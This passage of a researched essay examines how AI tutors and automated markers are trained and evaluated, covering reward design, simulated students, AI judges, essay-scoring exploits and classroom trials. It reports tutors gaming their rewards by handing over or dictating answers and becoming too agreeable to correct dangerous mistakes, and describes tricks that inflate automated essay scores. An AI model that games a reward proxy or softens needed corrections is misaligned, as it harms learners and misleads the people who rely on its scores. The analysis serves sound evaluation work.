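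Training may mainly have taught the tutors to withhold answers without being told to. On problems like those used in training, when the prompt told tutors not to reveal the answer, the largest model gave away solutions in 9 per cent of conversations both before and after training. The rate fell under the plain prompt, which did not include that instruction.

Training also reduced to zero the share of moves in which the tutor set the student to work independently. Good teachers withdraw their help gradually so that a pupil learns to start and finish a problem alone, but most of the benefit comes on later problems. Each of EDUARDO's training conversations covered one problem and ended with one test. Suppose constant help produces a gain of 0.25 on that test, while stepping back produces 0.20 and adds 0.03 on each of the next ten problems. Stepping back produces twice the total gain, 0.50, but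 earns a lower reward because the reward includes only the gain on the first test.

Encouragement, by contrast, was already rare before training. Affirmations made up 1.7 per cent of the model's moves then and 2.0 per cent afterwards. The reward provided no incentive to use them more often.

Independent work and kindness were both omitted from the reward, but independent work disappeared while kindness stayed where it was. An assumption in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features helps explain the difference. The theorem assumes that each omitted feature uses up limited resources. Independent work takes turns that the tutor could spend preparing the student for the test, whereas a few kind words use almost nothing. The reward does discount long messages, but only those above 150 tokens (roughly 110 words), and the trained tutor's messages averaged about 28 tokens.

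Anyone checking such a tutor by comparing its behaviour before and after training would see the loss of independent work, but no problem with encouragement. To notice that encouragement is missing, they need an idea of how much a pupil should get.

Preserving pupils' independent work and adding encouragement also require different remedies. Training conversations that covered several problems would give the tutor an incentive to let the pupil work independently. Developers can also penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour. This might have preserved some independent work, but Macina and colleagues had switched the penalty off. The penalty could not have made the tutor more encouraging, because the original model rarely gave encouragement. Developers would have to reward encouragement, include it in the training examples, or ask for it in the prompt.

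### Why the 2025 tutor did worse in the 2026 tests

Macina and colleagues also ran their own tests on the 2025 tutor, which gave away the solution in 83 per cent of conversations. In the original paper, the versions trained with a penalty did so in 3.4 to 25.1 per cent. Macina and colleagues don't explain the difference or identify which version they tested. The higher rate would be unsurprising if they tested the version trained without a penalty.

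That can't be the whole explanation, because the result for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B model rose just as sharply, from 29.3 per cent in the first paper to 93 per cent in the second. Nobody had changed that model, so the tests must have changed. At least four differences could have contributed.

The definition of handover became much stricter. In 2025 the judge's instructions allowed a teacher to confirm sound reasoning, correct mistakes and clarify ideas gradually. Under the 2026 rules, a tutor fails if it names the key method before the student has attempted the problem. It also fails if it asks a question that supplies the key step, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" The tutor in the calculator example would have failed for telling the student that the original number must be 9².

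The student began with an attempted solution in about half of the 2025 conversations. The 2026 student instead begins with its first thoughts or questions, so a tutor that names a method in its first reply is more likely to break the rule about attempts.

Conversations also became longer, and a tutor fails a conversation if it gives too much away even once. If a tutor had a 10 per cent chance of doing so in each message, it would fail 57 per cent of conversations with eight tutor messages and 69 per cent of those with eleven. Eight and eleven are roughly the maximum numbers of tutor messages in the two papers. The tutors also received different instructions, and the judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of a smaller model, Gemma3-27B. Nobody has tested these changes separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

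A school should therefore not compare handover rates from different papers. Comparisons within one paper are safer, and on the stricter test they make the 2025 method look weaker, since its tutor did only 10 points better than the untrained model. The tutor may have learned to avoid what its own judge rejected while still asking leading questions that the later judge would count as handovers. That would be a familiar kind of proxy failure, but it is hard to be confident without knowing which version was tested.

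The strictest definition may not be the best, because a pupil who has tried three times and is close to tears may need someone to show her the method. EDUARDO's instructions allow this only with a different example, and only after a genuine attempt has failed.

### Rewards for safety and emotional support

When a reward leaves out something valuable, an obvious response is to add it. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor that leads groups of simulated medical students through a case by asking questions, and the group is meant to reach the diagnosis itself. They ran into two problems when they tried general rewards for "education quality".

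When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it early. The 2025 maths tutor failed in the same way when trained without a penalty. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or avoided corrections when a student proposed something dangerous. Both results come from early, exploratory runs, and the paper doesn't report how often either happened.

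The second failure shows the risk of using a score for warmth to correct EDUARDO's lack of encouragement. If a pupil says that a half plus a third is two fifths, the most pleasant reply is to praise her thinking and move on, but a teacher who cares about her has to tell her, kindly, that she has made a mistake. A tutor can score highest for friendly wording when it doesn't mention the mistake.

He and colleagues responded by scoring the teaching process separately from the result and adding a veto. Any response with a critical failure, such as unsafe medical advice, gets a reward of −15, whatever its tone. The veto applied to 8 to 12 per cent of responses early in training and fewer than 2 per cent later. That fall shows that the tutor learned to avoid what the judging model counts as critical failures, which doesn't necessarily make it safe. A version trained without the veto scored 6.92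 out of 10 for professionalism and safety, compared with 8.26 for the full version, though a model also gave those scores. Medical education experts rated the final tutor highly, as did 200 medical students who tried it, but the study did not measure what the students learned.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, made emotional support an explicit part of the reward for a maths tutor. A judge model scores each conversation on eight qualities:

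- accuracy
- avoiding premature answers
- completeness
- manageable explanations
- guiding questions
- encouraging reflection
- adapting to the student
- emotional support

Emotional support means keeping an encouraging tone and treating mistakes as chances to learn. All the qualities are averaged with equal weight, so high scores on the others can make up for a lack of warmth.

On a separate test with an outside judge, scores for encouraging reflection rose from 37.0 to 82.6 out of 100, and scores for avoiding premature answers rose from 41.1 to 76.5. The untrained model already sounded supportive to the judge, so the emotional support score had little room to rise and went from 90.7 to 93.3.

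The reward calculation may also have weakened the signal. The software groups scores into five bands, takes a little off for longer conversations, and then expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for eight conversations about the same problem. If all eight fall in the top band for emotional support, their scores differ only because of length. Suppose two of them last 6 and 10 turns. Their scores become 0.900 and 0.892, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into a large one. The part of the reward labelled emotional support would then favour the shorter conversation. Chang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

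The simulated student gave the tutor little practice in comforting a pupil, because it showed frustration or disengagement in only 2.9 per cent of its turns. Two older simulated students tested in the paper never showed either. A tutor can stay cheerful with such a student without ever having to notice that a pupil has stopped trying. Experienced teachers compared complete conversations without knowing which tutor was which. They preferred PEARL in 64 per cent of cases and the model it started from in 31 per cent. This supports the claim that the teaching improved overall, but it is only weak evidence about emotional support, because the simulated student had no feelings.

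### How closely does a simulated student resemble a pupil?

Developers can make a simulated student more realistic, but there is still little evidence that this produces better tutors. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the records of real learners and compared them with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, instructed to imitate the same learners. In chess, the trained simulators predicted a player's actual move 51 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4, which suggests that a strong general model is poor at reproducing a particular person's mistakes.

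The researchers then trained chess tutors with each kind of simulated student. Competitive players judged 90.5 per cent of responses from the tutor trained with the researchers' simulator to be free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6 per cent for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 and 75.7 per cent for a tutor with no such training. Each tutor received 74 ratings, so the gap between the last two is only three ratings and may be chance. The first tutor's lead is too large to dismiss as chance, but its reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board, which could account for much of its accuracy. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of a realistic student.

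EDUARDO's student, Llama-3.1-8B, makes real errors because it can't reliably solve the problems, which is an advantage over a model told to act confused. But its weaknesses may differ from a 12-year-old's, and a tutor trained with only one student may become good at correcting that student's errors in particular. Macina and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the tutor still performed well with a different simulated student. That is some reassurance, though the second student was also a language model.

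The findings about the separate parts of the reward are less secure than those about the finished tutors. The researchers trained each reduced version only once, and only at the smallest model size. A second run from a different random starting point might have produced a handover rate some way from 61 per cent, although the gap from 31 per cent is wide enough that it probably reflects the missing conditions. The figures for teaching moves come from the largest model, so they don't show which part of the reward caused each change. Both ETH Zurich projects covered only maths, where software can check an answer. A tutor helping with an essay would need a judge's opinion even to tell whether the student had succeeded.

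Other researchers use similar methods. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that 15 trained a tutor specifically to teach and 14 used simulated students. They describe the judge and the simulated student as "part of the method, not a neutral instrument", and warn that a simulated student that is easy to exploit will reward the wrong behaviour unnoticed. They also describe a trade-off much like the one in CK-12's data. Scoring every message gives the tutor plenty to learn from but is easier to game, while waiting for a later result measures learning more closely but gives a noisier signal.

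Simulated students can't yet be used to measure what a pupil remembers later. Yang and colleagues list modeling how people retain and forget knowledge over many lessons as future work. Until simulated students can forget, training with them won't reward a tutor for returning on Friday to what a pupil found difficult on Monday.

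## Can AI judge good teaching and good writing?

Most of the tutors trained with simulated students also depended on an AI judge to score their teaching. Developers use AI judges for pupils' writing too. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) describes training a system to mark essays and write feedback, with rewards based on a marking rubric. A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in ordinary use. If a judge overrates long explanations, a teacher can ignore its report on her lesson, but a tutor trained on its scores will learn to give every pupil long explanations.

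### Ratings of real lessons

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested 16 language models on transcripts of American maths lessons for fourth- and fifth-graders, who are about 9 to 11 years old. The lessons came from an earlier study of roughly 350 teachers in four school districts. Trained experts had watched the lessons on video and rated them, and the earlier study had also produced value-added measures for the teachers. The models read part of a lesson and rated it on seven dimensions:

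- the teacher's explanations
- how well she got to the root of pupils' errors
- pupils' own questions and reasoning
- precision in mathematical language
- behaviour management
- dialogue about the content
- positive climate, meaning warmth, respect and enjoyment

Some raters are more generous than others, so Hardy and Kim compared how raters ordered the lessons instead of comparing the ratings themselves. They used Kendall's τ, which takes every possible pair of lessons and checks whether two sources agree about which is better. If there are no ties,

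τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs.

It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite orders. Suppose there are three lessons, A, B and C, which form three pairs.

| Pair | Better lesson, according to experts | According to the model | According to learning gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | B |
| A and C | A | A | A |
| B and C | B | C | B |

The model's order matches the experts' on two pairs and differs on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The experts' order has the same τ with learning gains. But the model's order matches learning gains on only one pair, so its τ with them is −0.33. A model's ranking can therefore partly match the experts' ranking, which partly matches learning gains, and still tend to place lessons higher when the teachers' pupils learn less.

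In the real data, Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with learning gains on four of the seven dimensions: behaviour management, dialogue, precise language and dealing with errors. Models whose ratings matched the experts' more closely did not match learning gains any better, and in many cases matched them less well. Models designed to reason at length did no better than ordinary ones.

The models' ratings also agreed more with one another than with the experts' ratings. Each model's ratings on different dimensions tended to rise and fall together, as if they all reflected a general impression of the lesson. Hardy and Kim think the models learned a shared idea of good teaching from their training text, which contains almost no real primary-school lessons.

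The experts' own ratings were only weakly related to learning gains, with τ between 0.03 and 0.14. This is unsurprising, because a rating covers about 15 minutes of teaching and the value-added measure covers a year. Hardy and Kim compare the task to predicting a baseball pitcher's results from a few innings. A model with a τ close to zero would therefore be only slightly worse than an expert, but for dealing with errors, the typical model's τ was about −0.15.

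### Why combining models didn't help

Combining several AI models can cancel out their individual errors, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80 per cent of the time, and their agreement makes it seem more reliable than it is.

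Hardy and Kim tried two ways of combining the models' ratings. The first gave more weight to models that had done well on a test of teaching knowledge, which moved the typical τ for dealing with errors from about −0.15 to −0.28. The second kept only the lessons that every model in a group rated the same, which produced τ values below −0.2 for behaviour management.

The result for dealing with errors needs some caution. Even the experts' ratings on this dimension passed only five of the seven checks that Hardy and Kim used to confirm a link with learning gains. A transcript full of corrections may also come from a class that is making many mistakes, so the models could have been giving higher scores to classes that were struggling. Hardy and Kim didn't test this explanation.

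Hardy and Kim also estimated how much of the error a developer could remove by choosing a different model or prompt. They defined error as the squared difference between a model's standardised rating and the teacher's standardised value-added measure. The choice of model accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in error, and the choice among three kinds of prompt accounted for 2 per cent. Their main figure of 15 per cent seems to also include the effects of particular combinations of models, prompts and dimensions.

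The other 85 per cent of the error includes 33 percentage points that came from particular models or prompts doing unusually well or badly on particular transcripts, so it was not all common to the models. A better choice could in principle reduce that part too, but nobody knows in advance which model will suit which lesson. The estimates are also imprecise, since the share due to prompts alone could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 58 per cent. The study supports the conclusion that trying other models and prompts is unlikely to fix the ratings reliably. It is weaker evidence that the models' shared training causes the problem, and newer models might do better.

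### Checking one proxy against another

Hardy and Kim call learning gains the "intended impact" of teaching, but they measure learning by gains in maths scores. They acknowledge the noise in value-added measures, and they reduced the risk from coaching for the state test by also using a low-stakes test written for the earlier study, but they are still checking one proxy for good teaching against another.

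Suppose a teacher listens to an anxious boy and brings him back into the lesson, and a model rates her highly for it. If her pupils' maths scores rise by only an average amount, that rating counts as an error in the study. In North Carolina, the teachers who improved attendance and graduation were often not those who raised scores, so some of the models' apparent errors might be correct judgements about benefits that the maths tests don't measure. The study provides no evidence of this, but it can't rule it out.

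Positive climate, the dimension closest to care, is one of the three that Hardy and Kim left out of the comparison with learning gains. They wanted four clearly different dimensions, so they chose one from each group of related ones. In any case, a transcript would be a poor basis for rating warmth because it leaves out tone of voice and facial expressions.

Value-added measures also leave out most questions of justice, because they average over pupils. A model that ranked lessons perfectly by value-added would rate a teacher who raised every pupil's score by two points the same as one who raised half the class by four and the rest by none.

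The findings still matter despite this criticism. Schools should raise maths scores, among other things, and the teachers who raised them in Chetty and colleagues' study also raised their pupils' later earnings. If a judge tends to rate teaching higher when pupils learn less, it is a bad choice for training a maths tutor unless there is good evidence that it measures something else of value. But even a judge whose ratings matched learning gains perfectly could still train a tutor to neglect care.

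### What automated marking is fitted to

*Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) defines the aim of automated essay marking as approximating the grade that a person using a rubric would give. An early system from 1966, Project Essay Grade, predicted human marks from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Both these features and the human marks are proxies for good writing.

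Researchers usually measure agreement between software and human markers with quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − D/E.

D is the average squared difference between the two sets of marks, and E is what that average would be if the marks were paired at random. Squaring makes a three-mark disagreement count nine times as much as a one-mark disagreement. If D is 0.6 and E is 2, then κ is 0.7, the level testing specialists have recommended for automated marking.

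Language models don't reach this level consistently. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies published between 2022 and August 2025. Reported κ values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.7. Even within one study, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays. Agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed rubric and examples. Only three of the studies focused on primary-school children.

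Low agreement can also be the human markers' fault. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two markers grade each essay in Estonia's final school exam, and a third steps in if they differ by more than 30 per cent. In 2024, 8.5 per cent of 7,672 essays needed a third marker. Of the 96 pupils who appealed that year, 60 per cent got a higher mark, although pupils who appeal probably have unusually good grounds.

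Karjus and colleagues tested language models on about 1,500 essays from a trial exam and found that the models' marks agreed with human marks about as well as human markers agreed with one another. They still recommend that people make the final decision, which European Union law also requires for exams with serious consequences. They also cite earlier studies in which language models that marked students' writing in academic subjects tended to reward fluency over deeper reasoning. A system trained on such marks could learn to sound convincing without reasoning well.

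### Marks for nonsense

When pupils write honestly, length and unusual vocabulary often go along with good ideas, so software can use these features to predict essay marks fairly well. But a pupil who knows what the software rewards can add length and long words without adding ideas. High agreement with human markers on ordinary essays therefore doesn't show how the software will mark that pupil's work.

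Les Perelman, a retired professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a program called BABEL to show that essay-scoring software can reward incoherent writing. It takes three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense. Engadget (2014) quoted an example: "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." According to *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), BABEL's essays consistently got 5 or 6 out of 6 from e-rater, software that helped to mark an American exam for admission to graduate school. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman argued that a student could get a high score by inserting the right proxies into any paper, however incoherent.

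Researchers at the exam's maker responded by developing a filter to detect BABEL essays. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) reported that it could flag these essays without adversely affecting a large set of essays written in good faith. They also acknowledged that BABEL was only one way of gaming the system.

Later markers used neural networks, which find their own patterns in essays people already marked, but they had similar weaknesses. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), two of them gave a BABEL essay 22 and 18 out of 30. One took marks off for obscure words, so fancy vocabulary alone doesn't explain the scores. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found that such markers gave credit for the statement that the world is flat if it came at the start of an essay. In another study, adding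 a second copy of an essay to the end raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

Markers based on recent language models resist these tricks much better. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that their own company built with GPT-5 models. It scores short answers about how a student would handle a difficult situation, such as a quarrel between two friends leading a project. They altered 545 answers and scored them again on a scale from 1 to 5.

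| Change to the answer | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Sentence added naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Sentence added restating the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |

Repeating the answer now lowered the score, and padding it made almost no difference. The system also gave very low scores to answers written for a different question. As its designers intended, it mostly ignored bad spelling, even with up to 30 per cent of the characters wrong.

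Only the stock sentence raised scores: "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." The average rose by 0.17, a small effect. But the test is supposed to measure skills such as empathy and teamwork, and a student can memorise that sentence without having either. Scores also became less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained most. If the scores began to matter for admission to a course, many more students would learn such phrases.

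*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) found similar resistance in AI markers that compare short answers with a reference answer. Attempts to manipulate them nearly always lowered the score. But in both studies, researchers chose the tricks beforehand. Training a system on a marker's scores is a harder test, because the system can try thousands of variations and keep whatever raises the score. This is how the maths tutors learned to dictate answers for a simulated student to repeat.

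Even an automated marker that cannot be tricked can fail to measure something that matters to a teacher. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) reports that automated markers and language models often gave harmful essays higher scores than sound argumentative ones. A rubric for structure and style might justify some of those marks, since a hateful essay can be well organised. But a teacher who read one would probably talk to the pupil who wrote it, and a school that used only the marks would not know there was a need to.

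### Scoring dependence and attachment

If judges overlook such things, developers can ask for them explicitly. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, built a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for harms that AI tutors might cause in maths, physics and chemistry. It has 11 categories, divided into 48 more specific risks. One category concerns the pupil's relationship with the tutor and covers three risks:

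- trusting the tutor as an unquestionable authority
- depending on it to decide what to do next
- becoming emotionally attached to it

A reply counts as encouraging attachment if its wording invites the pupil to treat the AI as a main source of emotional support, personal validation or companionship.

The benchmark has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations. A language model wrote the student's five to eight messages for each conversation in advance, and the student presses the tutor harder with each one. In one conversation, a student asks for help with a problem about the price of socks, then for a step-by-step explanation, then for the answer, and finally begs the tutor to do it all. Three other models judge whether each response is harmful, and the majority decides.

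Hazra and colleagues tested ten models that anyone can download and one commercial model, GPT-5-mini. They concluded that every model was harmful in more than 60 per cent of cases in at least five categories. Their results for single questions don't support this for GPT-5-mini, which exceeded 60 per cent in only one to three categories, depending on the subject. Larger models were not reliably safer. Within a model family, the largest model had a lower rate of harm than the smallest in 17 of 33 comparisons and a higher rate in 14.

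Harm in the relationship category rose from an average of 17.7 per cent for single questions to 77.8 per cent for conversations. Hazra and colleagues interpret this as tutors getting worse under sustained pressure. However, as in the tests of answer handover, a single lapse fails a whole conversation. If each reply had an independent 17.7 per cent chance of being harmful, 62 per cent of conversations with five replies would fail, and 79 per cent of those with eight. The higher figure could therefore come mostly from having more chances to fail. It is still relevant to schools, since real pupils have long conversations, but it doesn't establish that tutors behave worse as a conversation goes on.

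It is also unclear how much of the 77.8 per cent reflects attachment, because the paper gives one figure for all three relationship risks. A student begging for the answer to a sock problem seems much more likely to reveal dependence than attachment. The judges' instructions for conversations begin by asking about missing hints, a lack of open questions or the given risk, but end by telling the judge to decide on the given risk alone, so some judges may have recorded ordinary poor teaching as harm to the relationship.

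The student's messages are fixed, so nothing the tutor writes can change them. The paper also reports how often the student "learns more", with results between about 5 and 13 per cent, but these figures can't measure a tutor's effect on a student who never responds to the tutor. For the same reason, the benchmark can't measure care in Noddings's sense, which requires the pupil to recognise the care and respond to it.

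Two doctoral students with teaching experience also labelled a sample of the responses, and the paper reports good agreement (a kappa of 0.76). It doesn't make clear whether this measures the students' agreement with the AI judges or only with each other. Using three judges from different companies is less reassuring than it seems, because the models in Hardy and Kim's study made such similar mistakes.

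### Would a better benchmark solve the problem?

Hazra and colleagues could correct many of these faults by reporting attachment separately, letting the simulated student react, and writing conversations in which a lonely pupil wants company more than an answer. Even an imperfect benchmark of this kind would be useful, because a developer who has never tested for attachment may not know that a tutor tells pupils it will always be there for them. A few hundred test conversations could reveal this.

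Scoring a tutor's wording can't show whether a child becomes attached to the tutor. Some pupils might grow attached to a tutor that never writes an affectionate word, because it is always available. Others might enjoy a friendly tutor and still spend as much time with their friends as before.

A benchmark would also become less informative once developers trained tutors to do well on it. The easiest way to lower an attachment score might be to add a reminder to every message that the tutor is only a machine and that the pupil should talk to an adult, but pupils would soon stop reading it. Training could also make the tutor colder, because cold replies carry little risk of attachment. Hazra and colleagues partly guard against this by including a separate risk for flat, impersonal replies that ignore a pupil's effort or confusion. A developer using both scores would still have to decide how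 much warmth is right, which depends on the pupil. A shy child who has just failed a test may need encouragement that would be excessive for a classmate who already talks to the tutor every evening.

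## What do classroom trials of AI tools measure?

Only trials with real learners can show what people learn from an AI tool, because benchmarks score a tutor's messages and simulated students can't forget what they were taught. The result of a trial depends on when researchers test the learners. A pupil might solve more problems than her classmates while using a chatbot, do no better than them on a test without it that afternoon, and remember less than them a month later. All three results could be accurate, but schools have most reason to care about the second and third. The first is the easiest to measure and often makes the tool look best.

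### Tests with and without the tool

In 2025 Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with about 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey, who practised maths in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. One group used GPT-4 through a plain chat window, another used a version that drew on guidance from teachers and withheld answers, and a third had no AI. Both chatbots improved pupils' practice work, and the version that withheld answers improved it more.

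Pupils took the exams without AI. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for Stanford University in November 2026. If pupils who practised without AI averaged 60 marks, the plain chatbot's users would average about 50. The guarded tutor avoided this harm but produced no clear gain over practice without AI. A school that looked only at practice work would therefore have ranked practice without AI last, even though pupils who practised that way did as well as any others on the exam.

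It is unclear why the guarded tutor didn't improve exam results. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest that pupils may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. Withholding answers isn't always better, either. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. The students given hints felt more encouraged and more independent, but that doesn't show they could do the work alone.

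Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave Harvard undergraduates one physics lesson in a well-designed active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Learning gains were roughly twice as large with the tutor. The comparison was demanding because the alternative was good teaching rather than a textbook. But Oreopoulos and Low (2026) point out in *One Click Away* that the students took the test immediately after the lesson. The result therefore doesn't show how much physics they remembered by the end of the course.

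Delayed tests have produced mixed results. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic, and those with AI knew more straight afterwards and a week later. Barcaui gave 85 Brazilian business students a surprise test 45 days after they had prepared a presentation, and those who had used ChatGPT scored lower. But they had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, which may explain much of the difference. Walker and colleagues conclude that the research still can't establish whether any learning gains last.

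A study of ALEKS, a maths program, shows how chatbots can affect learning even when no school has adopted them. Pupils can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but a graph problem takes much more effort to copy. Rismanchian and colleagues used 3.2 million records to compare the two kinds of problem before and after the release of ChatGPT. By late 2025, high school pupils were spending 31 per cent less time on word problems, according to the think tank FutureEd, and about as long as before on graph problems. Anyone monitoring only homework speed would have seen this as an improvement. But on supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by about 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A pupil with an 80 per cent chance of being right (odds of 4 to 1) would drop to 75 per cent (3 to 1).

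### Stanford's two reviews

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., March 2026) found only 20 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect among more than 800 papers on AI in schools. None of the 20 tested a tool for pupils in an American school. By November, the number of such studies had risen to 52, including five of pupils in American schools.

Those five studies are a weak basis for decisions. One is the ALEKS analysis, and another tested 58 high school pupils recruited through a research firm. Two compared pupils who used Coursemojo, an AI program for reading and writing, with pupils who had ordinary lessons. Only the fifth was a large randomised trial in ordinary classrooms, and its pupils practised for only one lesson.

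The two Coursemojo studies also show why the choice of test matters. In Tennessee, pupils who used the program did better on all the tests. In Texas, they scored 10.5 points higher on the state's test but not significantly higher on MAP, a separate test that many districts use to track progress. This difference resembles the gap between state tests and audit tests, although MAP may have covered less of what the program taught.

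Walker and colleagues found AI more promising for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce their work. Neither use reliably improves learning. Students often like AI tools that don't help them learn. In an experiment in England, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. They preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who relied on it alone understood and remembered the least. Enjoyment has value in itself, but a satisfaction survey would have been a poor measure of learning here.

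Summaries of the research can be much more positive than the trials themselves. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. All 39 had reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. That uniformity should itself have been a warning, since the Stanford reviewers found many trials with no benefit and several with harm.

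### Separating the AI from the rest of the program

Schools that adopt an AI tutor usually change other things at the same time. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who were behind in maths already attended daily small-group remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, the sessions switched to practice on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving answers. The other grades kept a mix of teacher-led practice and other software.

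The switch raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. The estimated effect was 0.14 for pupils who took part throughout the second year, when they practised most. But earlier research would predict similar gains from Khan Academy without AI. Most pupils rarely consulted Khanmigo, even after a mistake, so extra practice probably accounts for much of the benefit. The trial is good evidence for the programme as a whole, but it only weakly supports the claim that the AI tutor helped.

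Oreopoulos and colleagues tested the effect of the tutor alone in the single-lesson trial, which involved almost 7,000 pupils in the same district. All the pupils used a practice program called NUMI, and half were randomly assigned a version with an AI tutor. Pupils with the tutor got through fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, they did no better overall on a short test than pupils without the tutor.

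The researchers also randomly required some pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among these pupils, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on one type of question they had practised, although this could be chance. A school's dashboard might label three correct answers in a row "mastery". The rule raised the share of pupils who managed this on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but produced no clear gain on the test a week later.

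### A gain in Arizona and a loss in Maryland

Two studies released in October 2026, both led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, had seemingly opposite results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the first, which followed 6,000 middle school pupils in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor that helps through text, speech and drawings on a virtual whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

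This comparison can't show that Goblins caused the difference, because pupils who choose to practise, or whose teachers make sure they do, may have improved anyway. Matching pupils on earlier scores only partly solves this problem, since two pupils with the same score may differ in how hard they will work.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 university instructors to receive an AI assistant for their classes. Among classes in the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

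Random assignment makes this the stronger design, but the result is puzzling. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that only 15 per cent of students in the study used the assistant. If it harmed only its users, their grades would have had to drop by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15) to produce the average loss. Even with twice as many users, they would have had to drop by over 1.2. Neither drop is believable. Perhaps instructors taught or graded differently once their classes had the assistant, or chance put stricter graders in one group, which can easily happen with 30 people. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Website activity is also only a proxy for studying, since a student can read a book without leaving a record.

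The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the Arizona study compared keen users with other pupils, while the Maryland trial compared everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't. A randomised trial of Goblins might find a smaller benefit, or none.

The Arizona study was one of a set that Accelerate, an American non-profit, commissioned for 2025–26. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes evaluations covering about 21,000 pupils in 14 states, all of which compare users with similar pupils who didn't use the tool. Accelerate promised to publish every result, and the companies agreed to take part before they knew what it would be. This protects against a common source of bias, the withholding of bad results, but not against differences in motivation between users and non-users. The evaluations measure whether pupils learn more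 if a school buys the product, so even if every result were favourable, they wouldn't show whether those pupils felt lonelier or more bored.

### Motivation, relationships and gaps between pupils

A second Turkish trial shows what researchers can miss if they measure only exam scores. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some of 193 teachers a chatbot for planning lessons, writing assessments and similar work. Over a semester, their pupils' average exam scores did not change significantly, but the pupils became less motivated and somewhat less confident, although nobody had told them about the chatbot. Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that the pupils found lessons less interesting, enjoyable and important.

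Teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce materials, which they accepted with little revision. This might explain the pupils' loss of motivation, but the trial doesn't establish that it does. The trial measured motivation through pupils' own answers, and Duckworth had warned against using such answers to rank schools. Her objection is weaker in a randomised trial with no stakes, because nobody gains from coaching the answers.

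The table lists some of the main studies with school pupils. All but the Goblins study used random assignment. The last column shows what Stanford's review or the researchers report about relationships, motivation, independence or gaps between groups.

| Tool and place | Pupils | Length | Main result | Other outcomes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
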